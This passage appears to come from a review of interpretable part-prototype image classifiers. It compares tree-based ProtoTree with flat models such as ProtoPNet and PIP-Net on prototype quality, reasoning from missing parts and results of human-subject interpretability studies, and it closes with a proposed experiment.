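For an average ProtoTree prototype, even the most common part appears in only one or two of the ten squares. The PIP-Net paper attributes low purity partly to small models, which can keep the number of prototypes low by using one for several unrelated features. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since ProtoPool is flat, has as many prototypes as ProtoTree and reaches a purity of 0.36.

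Misplaced pictures probably explain part of ProtoTree's low score. If about half of its matched squares lie almost entirely off the bird, as Xu-Darme and colleagues found, those squares can rarely contain a body part, even when the vector describes one. PIP-Net's finer grid gives it an advantage because it locates matches more precisely. The score of 0.14 is therefore better evidence against ProtoTree's pictures than against its prototypes, though this distinction is of little help to someone who has only the pictures.

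The measure is also less suited to a tree than to a flat model, because it takes the ten best matches from all the photographs, including those of birds that would never reach the node under hard routing. A node that only has to separate two warblers might respond consistently to their throats, yet have gull wings as its ten best matches. A prototype for "anything bright blue" scores poorly too, although a person would easily understand it.

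Later benchmarks do little to separate these explanations. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) implemented 22 measures and used PRP for the pictures, but compared only ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. It left out hierarchical models, partly because code to visualize them was lacking. Repeating the purity test on a ProtoTree, using PRP's locations and only the bird images that reach each node, would show how much of the low score comes from the prototypes.

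### Unclear prototypes near the root

Nauta and colleagues observed that ProtoTree's prototypes are sometimes less clear and meaningful near the root than near the leaves. They think the cause is the binary tree, in which every node has to divide its species into two groups with a single patch. Near a leaf, a node may only have to separate two species, which a colored throat or a wing bar can do. At the root of a balanced tree, a patch has to separate about 100 species from another 100, and few visible features are shared by one half of the species but absent from the other.

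Xu-Darme and colleagues found no apparent link between a prototype's depth in the tree and the size of the image area responsible for its matches. This makes it less likely that root prototypes are unclear simply because they cover more of the photograph.

An unclear root matters more than any other unclear node because it is on every path. Every explanation begins with a test the reader can't judge, and a wrong branch there rules out the most species. Nauta and colleagues propose nodes with several prototypes and more than two branches. ProtoTree defines each split only by its prototype, whereas HComP-Net takes its splits from the taxonomy and so has them even where no prototype is clear.

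### A leaf for the catbird, sky for the nuthatch

One ProtoTree separates the gray catbird from the black tern with a prototype that shows a green leaf. In the training photographs, terns usually appear against sky or water. On another path, a white-breasted nuthatch has to match prototypes that show a dark tail, an eye, a patch of sky, a white chest and a blue-gray wing.

These nodes are defects if the goal is to recognize birds. A catbird photographed against the sky could go down the tern's branch, and testing would rarely reveal the problem because the test photographs come from the same collection and have similar backgrounds.

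Nauta and colleagues also consider background prototypes useful because they reveal shortcuts the model has learned. They suggest letting people replace such a prototype with a patch they choose. A person can find the picture of a leaf in the printed tree before using the model, while an ordinary network can learn the same shortcut without showing it. Replacement matters more in a tree than in a flat model, where someone can delete a background prototype and keep the rest of the sum, because deleting a tree node would leave its two subtrees with no test to choose between them.

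The disclosure is only useful if the picture shows what the node tests. PRP moved nearly all of ProtoTree's apparent background prototypes at least partly onto the bird, so the green leaf could be an error in the picture. Replacing the prototype might then remove a sound test of the catbird's plumage. Painting over the leaf in the photograph would help to check this. If the similarity doesn't change, the node wasn't measuring the leaf.

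### When a part is missing

ProtoTree takes a node's left branch when it finds no match for the prototype. An absence has no location, so it can't be marked in the photograph, even with a better picture of the prototype. Xu-Darme and colleagues applied their tests only to right branches, where ProtoTree finds a match. In a perfectly balanced tree with equally common species, half of all decisions go left, and these tests can't confirm any of them.

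A part can also be missing from the photograph without being missing from the bird. Take the scarlet tanager from the first worked example of a ProtoTree, and suppose that foliage now hides its black wing. The closest latent patch is 1.6 from the black-wing prototype, so the right weight at that node falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Everything else stays the same:

| | Wing visible | Wing hidden |
|---|---|---|
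| Right weight at the black-wing node | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Output for scarlet tanager | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Output for summer tanager | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The explanation now reads "red chest, no black wing, therefore summer tanager". A summer tanager with its red wing in full view could produce the same numbers. The node reduces the photograph to one distance, which can't distinguish a wing of another color from a hidden wing.

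A flat score can give a more cautious result for the same photograph. Suppose both species get 4.0 points for a red chest, and each has a prototype for its own wing, black or red. With the wing hidden, each wing prototype might add only 0.2 points, so the species tie at 4.2. A tie is sensible because the visible parts of the bird fit both species.

A tree could learn some of this caution if its leaf for "no black wing" also gave scarlet tanagers a substantial probability, but most of ProtoTree's leaves give nearly all their probability to a single species.

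### Counting only what is there

PIP-Net avoids the problem by allowing no negative weights, so a missing prototype adds nothing to any score. The PIP-Net paper compares the result to a scoring sheet. If the photograph contains no relevant prototype, every class scores near zero, and the model can abstain.

Nauta and colleagues tested whether a PIP-Net trained on birds would reject photographs of other things. With thresholds set to accept 95% of bird photographs as familiar, it accepted only 8.1% of photographs of cats and dogs and 1.1% of photographs of cars. Unlike PIP-Net, ProtoTree cannot give every species a score of zero, because its probabilities for the bird species must add up to 100% even when the photograph shows a car.

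HComP-Net has the same restriction because it is meant to find shared traits. By contrast, Manogaran and colleagues describe ProtoTree's prototypes as purely discriminative. A node that separates two groups by a black wing gives a biologist a trait for only one of them.

There is still a good case for treating a missing feature as evidence when identifying birds. One black-wing node can tell the two tanagers apart, while a model that uses only positive evidence needs a second prototype for the summer tanager's red wing. Nauta and colleagues also argue that using absent features resembles human reasoning. Birdwatchers do rule out a species when a mark is missing, but they first check that the relevant part of the bird is in view.

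A tree's explanation could let the reader make that check by showing, at every left turn, the patch of the photograph that came closest to the prototype. If the patch shows a red wing, the reader can see that the wing is visible and isn't black. If it shows foliage, the reader has a reason to doubt the label. The patch would have to come from PRP or a similar method, since ProtoTree's own pictures often show foliage even when the match depends on the bird.

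## Whether people follow a tree more easily than a flat score

Showing readers the closest patch at every left turn would help only if they can judge whether two patches match. Researchers have tested how well people do this with prototype models, including ProtoTree. Others have tested how well people read ordinary decision trees, which have no pictures to compare.

### What it means to follow a model

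A person can follow a classifier in several senses, and each needs its own test:

| What the person can do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the decision | Show a photograph and the model's tests, and ask which species the model will choose |
| Spot an error | Show a prediction with its explanation, and ask whether the species is right |
| Find the faulty step | Show a wrong prediction, and ask which comparison led to it |
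| Feel that they understand | Ask people to rate their understanding or to choose the explanation they prefer |

People can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who reads "black wing absent, go left" can reproduce the tree's decision without noticing that foliage hides the wing. People who feel they understand a model may still believe most of its wrong predictions.

Trees seem most helpful for finding the step where a prediction went wrong. If each species has one leaf and the routing is hard, every wrong prediction can be traced to one node, where the photograph left the path to the correct leaf. A flat score may have no such step, because several slightly wrong similarities can add up to a wrong total.

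### The argument for trees

The claim that a tree is easier to follow depends on four premises:

1. The reader has fewer comparisons to check.
2. The comparisons come in a fixed order, so the reader can deal with one at a time.
3. Each comparison has a yes-or-no answer, so the reader has nothing to add up.
4. Looking at the pictures, the reader would give the same answers as the model.

The tree saves readers few comparisons when they want to know what supports the predicted species, but many more when they are asking why the model rejected the others.

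A fixed order also has a drawback, because the reader has to start at the root, where ProtoTree's prototypes are sometimes least clear. On a score sheet, the reader can start with the row that contributes most.

Yes-or-no answers spare the reader some arithmetic, but a computer can do it. They also hide how close a decision was, since branch weights of 0.55 and 0.99 both become "yes".

A tree depends on the fourth premise more than a flat score does, because a reader who misjudges one node ends up at a different leaf.

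Experiments with tabular data can test the first three premises without the fourth. Tabular data describes each case by named values, such as the number of legs an animal has. If a node tests whether the animal has a backbone, the reader can look up the answer and has no reason to dispute the result of the test.

### A tree against a weighted sum

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) made the closest comparison of a tree with a weighted sum in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, much as flat prototype scoring does with similarities.

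The participants first worked out each model's yes-or-no output for a given input. They then predicted the output after a small change to one value, without space to redo the whole calculation.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the output | 77% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Predict the output after a change | 77% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
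| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% | 25% |

The tree did clearly better than the weighted sum on both tasks. The inputs were meaningless numbers labeled with letters, so prior knowledge couldn't help with either model.

However, much of the tree's lead may come from the arithmetic. For the logistic regression, participants had to multiply decimals, some negative, add the products and enter the total into a formula, whereas the tree only required them to compare numbers with thresholds. ProtoPNet's score sheet comes with the calculations already done, so its readers would avoid most arithmetic errors.

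Slack and colleagues also found that people made more mistakes on a tree when its path required more operations. By their count, each extra decision adds three operations, so a path of 5 decisions takes 17 and a path of 10 takes 32. They found no clear trend for logistic regression, perhaps because those models covered a narrower range of operation counts.

### What slows people down in a tree

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied which properties of a tree make it hard to use. They wrote 98 questions about small trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. Of the 69 respondents, 52 (including 26 students and 19 data-mining experts) answered every question, and the other 17 completed only the classification task.

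| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which properties would have to change for another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The strongest influence was how far down the tree people had to read to answer the question. In the classification task, reading further significantly increased time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16, but it didn't affect accuracy. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall, but not statistically significantly.

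The depth of the whole tree mattered much less. Respondents compared two nine-leaf trees, one with a depth of 2 and the other with a depth of 4. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally easy to understand, the average rating was 0.15. The number of leaves had a clearer effect. Over 90% of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10.

These results suggest that a long path takes people longer to follow but needn't cause errors if every test is clear. They don't settle the matter for ProtoTree, though, because the largest tree in the survey had 11 leaves and paths of at most 7 decisions, while a pruned ProtoTree for birds has about 203 leaves and an average path of 8.3 decisions.

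Negation may be more relevant to prototype trees. People took longer and made more errors when they had to check a negated statement, and negation had a larger effect than reading depth, leaves or branching. A left turn in ProtoTree stands for a negative statement, such as "no black wing", so it may be harder to follow than a right turn even if the picture is clear.

Piltaver and colleagues also showed respondents the same kind of tree with meaningful names and with meaningless ones, and respondents favored the meaningful names by an average of 1.54 on the same scale. A ProtoTree node has a picture but no name, so the reader has to work out what it tests. Taxonomy networks such as HPnet name every node, which could make them easier to follow, but their prototypes still have no names.

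A tree may not be the clearest format, even for simple named tests. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared binary trees with two kinds of written rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the resulting class. Business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and they preferred them.

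This weakens the case for a branching layout but not the case against weighted sums, because a decision table, like a tree, uses yes-or-no conditions and requires no addition. Listing all combinations of 202 prototypes in a table would also be impractical.

### HIVE: testing ProtoTree on people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the main direct test of ProtoTree with people. It compares ProtoTree with ProtoPNet and two methods that produce heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM highlights the areas that influenced an ordinary network, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

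The researchers ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each study tested one method on one task with 50 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The models in the bird studies had similar accuracy (81.7% for ProtoTree, 79.9% for ProtoPNet and 81.0% for the network behind GradCAM), except for BagNet at 74.2%. Participants didn't see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

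Pilot users found the full ProtoTree overwhelming. Kim and colleagues describe it as having 511 decision nodes and up to 10 decision steps. So in their main task, they showed participants the model's decisions up to the last two nodes and asked them to judge only those two.

*HIVE* also simplified ProtoPNet, removing its heat maps, similarity scores, weights and totals and shuffling the prototypes, according to the paper's supplementary material. Participants therefore saw a set of matches rather than a real score sheet, which would have shown them which matches counted most.

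### Believing wrong predictions

One task measured whether people could spot errors. Each participant saw ten photographs, five with a correct prediction and five with a wrong one, and judged each prediction from its explanation. If the explanations expose errors, people should believe correct predictions much more often than wrong ones.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
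|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

ProtoTree's explanations made wrong predictions almost as believable as correct ones. People did better with ProtoPNet but still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. The difference between the two models is only suggestive, because individual scores varied widely and each study had only 50 participants. The models also made different mistakes, some of which may be easier to spot.

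In that study, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matched part of the photograph. These ratings don't account for the order of the decisions, so Kim and colleagues ran another version in which people picked the first step they disagreed with. Accuracy was 52.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

That chance level suggests that the score measures whether people correctly accepted or rejected the prediction. It doesn't measure how often they found the node where the tree went wrong. But people who can't tell wrong paths from right ones are unlikely to find the faulty node reliably.

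### The pictures or the tree?

To check whether participants did badly because they didn't understand decision trees, Kim and colleagues asked them warm-up questions about a tree with three decision nodes that classifies fruit. Participants answered 86.5% of them correctly, so most participants could follow branches to a leaf.

Participants had much more trouble with the prototype comparisons. They rated the similarity of each pair of patches from 1 to 4, and the correlation between their ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was only 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This may be partly because matches on a ProtoTree path often score above 0.95, so the scores vary little.

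The ratings also suggest that participants used the explanations as intended, basing their decisions on how similar the patches looked. On average, they rated prototypes 2.4 when they accepted ProtoTree's prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. Even when they accepted a prediction, they found the matches only moderately similar.

These results indicate that people had more trouble with the comparisons than with the tree form. Participants could follow a tree when its tests were simple, but they often couldn't see what ProtoTree's matches had in common. However, the fruit tree was very small, so its 86.5% doesn't show that people could follow a path of nine clear tests. The pilot users' reaction suggests that size is a separate problem.

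ProtoPNet had a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant agreement between its ranking of the matches and people's similarity ratings. The rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, which suggest some agreement, since negative values mean that higher-ranked matches received higher ratings. The p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what correlations of this size would give with only ten ranks, so the test could have missed a real relationship.

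### Why 33.8% and 54.5% aren't comparable

In HIVE's main task, participants had to find the correct species among four options, all for photographs that the prototype models had classified correctly. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. This looks like strong evidence for the flat model, but the two groups did different things:

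| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs per person | 4 | 10 |
| What people saw | Explanations for the model's four highest-scoring species | The model's decisions up to the last two nodes |
| What people did | Chose the explanation that seemed correct | Judged whether each of two prototypes was present |
| Wrong options | The model's next three choices | The other three leaves they could reach |
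| Correct answers | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With ProtoPNet, people could compare the four explanations. If one match looked odd, the other matches for that species could compensate. With ProtoTree, they had to decide whether a prototype matched closely enough to count as present, and a single mistake led to the wrong species.

If the two ProtoTree judgments were independent and equally difficult, an overall success rate of 33.8% would mean that people got each one right about 58% of the time (0.58² ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. At 58% per node, someone who judged all eight nodes on a typical path would reproduce the whole path only about 1% of the time.

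Showing only the end of the path probably made the task easier, because participants started in the correct part of the tree and judged only nodes near the leaves, where the prototypes are sometimes clearer. The score is therefore a serious reason to doubt that people can reproduce ProtoTree's decisions from the pictures. It doesn't show how well participants would have done with the same prototypes in a flat display.

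### Feeling that one understands

Participants' confidence in their understanding was a poor guide to their performance. In the study where they looked for the first doubtful step, they rated their understanding of ProtoTree at an average of 3.7 after the introduction and 3.5 after the task, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". After they learned their scores, the average rating fell to 3.2.

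Participants in the ProtoTree study also valued explanations that had barely helped them. After the task with four options, they said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they wanted it to be 5.1 percentage points more accurate than ProtoTree for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 9.2 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

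*HiBRIDGE* (2026) found a similar gap between preference and performance outside image classification, in a comparison of hierarchical and flat explanations of a robot that takes part in group conversations. Participants who saw both explanations side by side chose the hierarchical one significantly more often. But neither type made participants better at predicting what the robot would do next, even compared with having no explanation. A preference for trees would therefore be weak evidence that people follow them better.

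### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticized several parts of HIVE's design:

- It tested only two part-prototype models, on one dataset.
- It asked for ratings on a scale, although people may disagree about what "somewhat similar" means.
- It used species labels to judge the explanations, although participants probably didn't know the differences between 200 kinds of birds.
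- It showed the models' standard rectangles, which can include much more than the area that matched.
- It hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, unlike the models themselves.

The objection to the rectangles is most serious for ProtoTree. Xu-Darme and colleagues later found that its pictures often miss the pixels that matter, so HIVE's participants may have judged the wrong parts of the photographs. HIVE's scores, like ProtoTree's low part purity, are therefore better evidence against the pictures than against the prototypes.

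Hiding the scores is easier to defend, because participants who see that a match scores 0.99 may accept it without looking at the patches. HIVE mostly tested whether people can check the model's comparisons, which is a separate question from whether they can follow its calculation.

### Clear prototypes, unconvincing matches

Davoodi and colleagues ran experiments with six part-prototype models and a method that extracts visual concepts without classifying images. They used photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the areas where a model's response was strongest, instead of marking them with rectangles. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed hidden check questions.

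In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes at a time and chose the one that better showed an identifying part of the subject. In another, they chose which of two prototypes looked more like the patch it had matched. The researchers then repeated both experiments with the options "both" and "none", to learn how many prototypes and matches people found acceptable. The table includes TesNet, a flat model, because it did best on these measures.

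| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype preferred to another method's | 51.7% | 63.6% | 73.3% |
| Prototype acceptable | 65.5% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| Match preferred to another method's | 64.5% | 51.9% | 71.9% |
| Match acceptable | 40.4% | 35.0% | 43.0% |

People found almost 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable on their own, but only 35% of its matches. A prototype can clearly show a bird's head, and the model can still match it to something that doesn't look like that head. The two flat models did only slightly better on matches, so the problem isn't specific to trees.

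These results support HIVE's main finding with simpler questions, more models and better-drawn regions. But the outlines come from the models' own response maps, so they can't correct a map that highlights the wrong place.

The high score for individual prototypes is also limited evidence that they help people identify species, because participants judged only whether a patch showed why the photograph was of a bird. A patch showing an ordinary wing could score well without helping anyone tell two tanagers apart.

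Davoodi and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a model's decision from its ten strongest prototypes. This time, participants saw how strong each match was relative to the best one and which class each prototype belonged to, with classes numbered instead of named. They correctly predicted 96.0% of ProtoPNet's decisions, but only 48.8% of decisions by ProtoPool, a flat model whose prototypes belong to several classes.

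ProtoPNet's 96.0% shows that people can follow a flat calculation when they don't have to judge the matches. They could often find the answer by looking for the class number that appeared most often or had the strongest matches. The researchers also removed photographs where using only the ten strongest prototypes would have changed the model's decision. The result therefore can't be compared with the 54.5% in HIVE, where people saw neither scores nor classes.

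ProtoTree wasn't part of this test because its decisions don't fit a ranked list of prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues considered HIVE's tasks adequate for trees and cited its finding that people understood the tree structure. There is therefore no comparable figure for how well people follow a ProtoTree when all its matches and branch decisions are visible. They might do well, given the 86.5% on the fruit tree. If so, both formats would be easy to follow once the model supplies the answers.

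### A game of *Guess Who?*

Nauta and colleagues compared ProtoTree to the game *Guess Who?*. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) based a small user study on this comparison in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. They showed 15 people the prototypes for a class and asked them to choose it from a list of ten everyday classes, including ambulance, mosque and toaster, so participants didn't need to know about birds.

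Participants chose correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's. The researchers attribute the difference to the general prototypes near the top of the tree. On one path to "snowmobile", most of the pictures suggested an airplane, and only the last one, which showed snow, suggested a snowmobile.

ProtoPNet had a built-in advantage in this game because all its prototypes for a class come from photographs of that class, whereas ProtoTree's can come from any class below the node. A picture of an airplane's wing might work well for separating vehicles from furniture, but it would mislead someone trying to guess "snowmobile".

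The study therefore tested whether the pictures on a path look like the predicted class, though they don't have to in a tree. Players of *Guess Who?* also know the question and the answer at each step, while a ProtoTree user has to guess the question from a picture. The result still matters because people might treat the pictures on a path as examples of the predicted class, and those who do will often reach the wrong conclusion.

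The participants also judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class. They unanimously rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as useful. ProtoPNet still scored almost perfectly in the game because a few clear pictures were enough to reveal the class.

### Newer studies of flat models

More recent experiments suggest that better prototypes can make the comparisons easier. In the user study for *DisParQ* (2026), a model that learns part concepts without part labels, 120 participants saw a prototype and a new photograph with four marked regions. They had to choose the region that matched the prototype or answer "none of the above". They chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 52% with a third method, CFM. Guessing would give at most 25%.

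This task measures the skill that HIVE's participants lacked, but none of the three models is a tree. Even 69% accuracy would be low for a tree that relied on people to make its decisions, because a person who judged eight nodes independently at that rate would get the whole path right about 5% of the time.

*EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to ordinary pretrained networks, also without a tree. In one of its user studies, participants saw explanations for the two classes with the strongest responses and could tell them apart better than chance. A similar task would suit a tree, where a single node may separate the predicted species from another candidate.

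Such studies remain uncommon. Elhadri and colleagues found no agreed method for evaluating the explanations of part-prototype models. They note that tests with experts on real tasks are widely considered best but are rarely run because of the cost and effort. None of the user studies described here included taxonomy networks such as HPnet and HComP-Net, so it is unclear whether named groups like "waterfowl" help people follow a prototype model.

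### The missing experiment

HIVE and the *Guess Who?* study compared two separately trained models, so the prototypes, pictures and errors differed along with the format. To test whether the tree itself helps, researchers would need to show people the same prototypes and predictions in both formats.

Researchers could solve this by rewriting a hard ProtoTree as a flat score. Each leaf starts at 0 points and loses one for every test on its path where the photograph's answer differs from the one needed to reach that leaf. The leaf that the tree reaches stays at 0. Every other leaf loses at least one point, at the node where its path separates from the photograph's, so the leaf that the tree reaches always has the highest score.

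Here is the score for a red bird without black wings, using the small tree with three labels from the introduction to decision trees:

| Species | Red chest: yes | Black wings: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tanager | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Summer tanager | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black tern | −1 | Not on its path | −1 |

Both formats classify the photograph as a summer tanager, and they would agree on every other photograph too, so any difference in how well people follow them would have to come from the display. CHiQPM could provide another test, since it can present the same features as a sum or as a hierarchy.

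The experiment would randomly assign people to the tree or the flat score. Within each group, half would see the model's answer to every test, and the other half would judge the matches themselves. If unclear comparisons are the main obstacle, people should do much better with both formats when they can see the answers. If the tree form also helps, people given the tree should do better than those given the flat score, at least when they can see the answers.

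Participants would then try to predict the model's choice, decide whether it was right and find the faulty step. Researchers could score the last task exactly if each species had one leaf, because they would know where the photograph left the correct path. They should also vary path length, and they should draw the pictures with a method such as PRP so that misplaced rectangles don't make the prototypes seem worse than they are.

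The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. In HIVE's study of the first doubtful step, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With that much variation, about 64 people per format would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Comparing the format's effect when answers are visible with its effect when they are hidden would take more people.

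The participants should include birdwatchers as well as online workers, because a birdwatcher may recognize a wing bar that someone else would miss. Kim and colleagues suggest studying how bird experts would choose between explanation methods.
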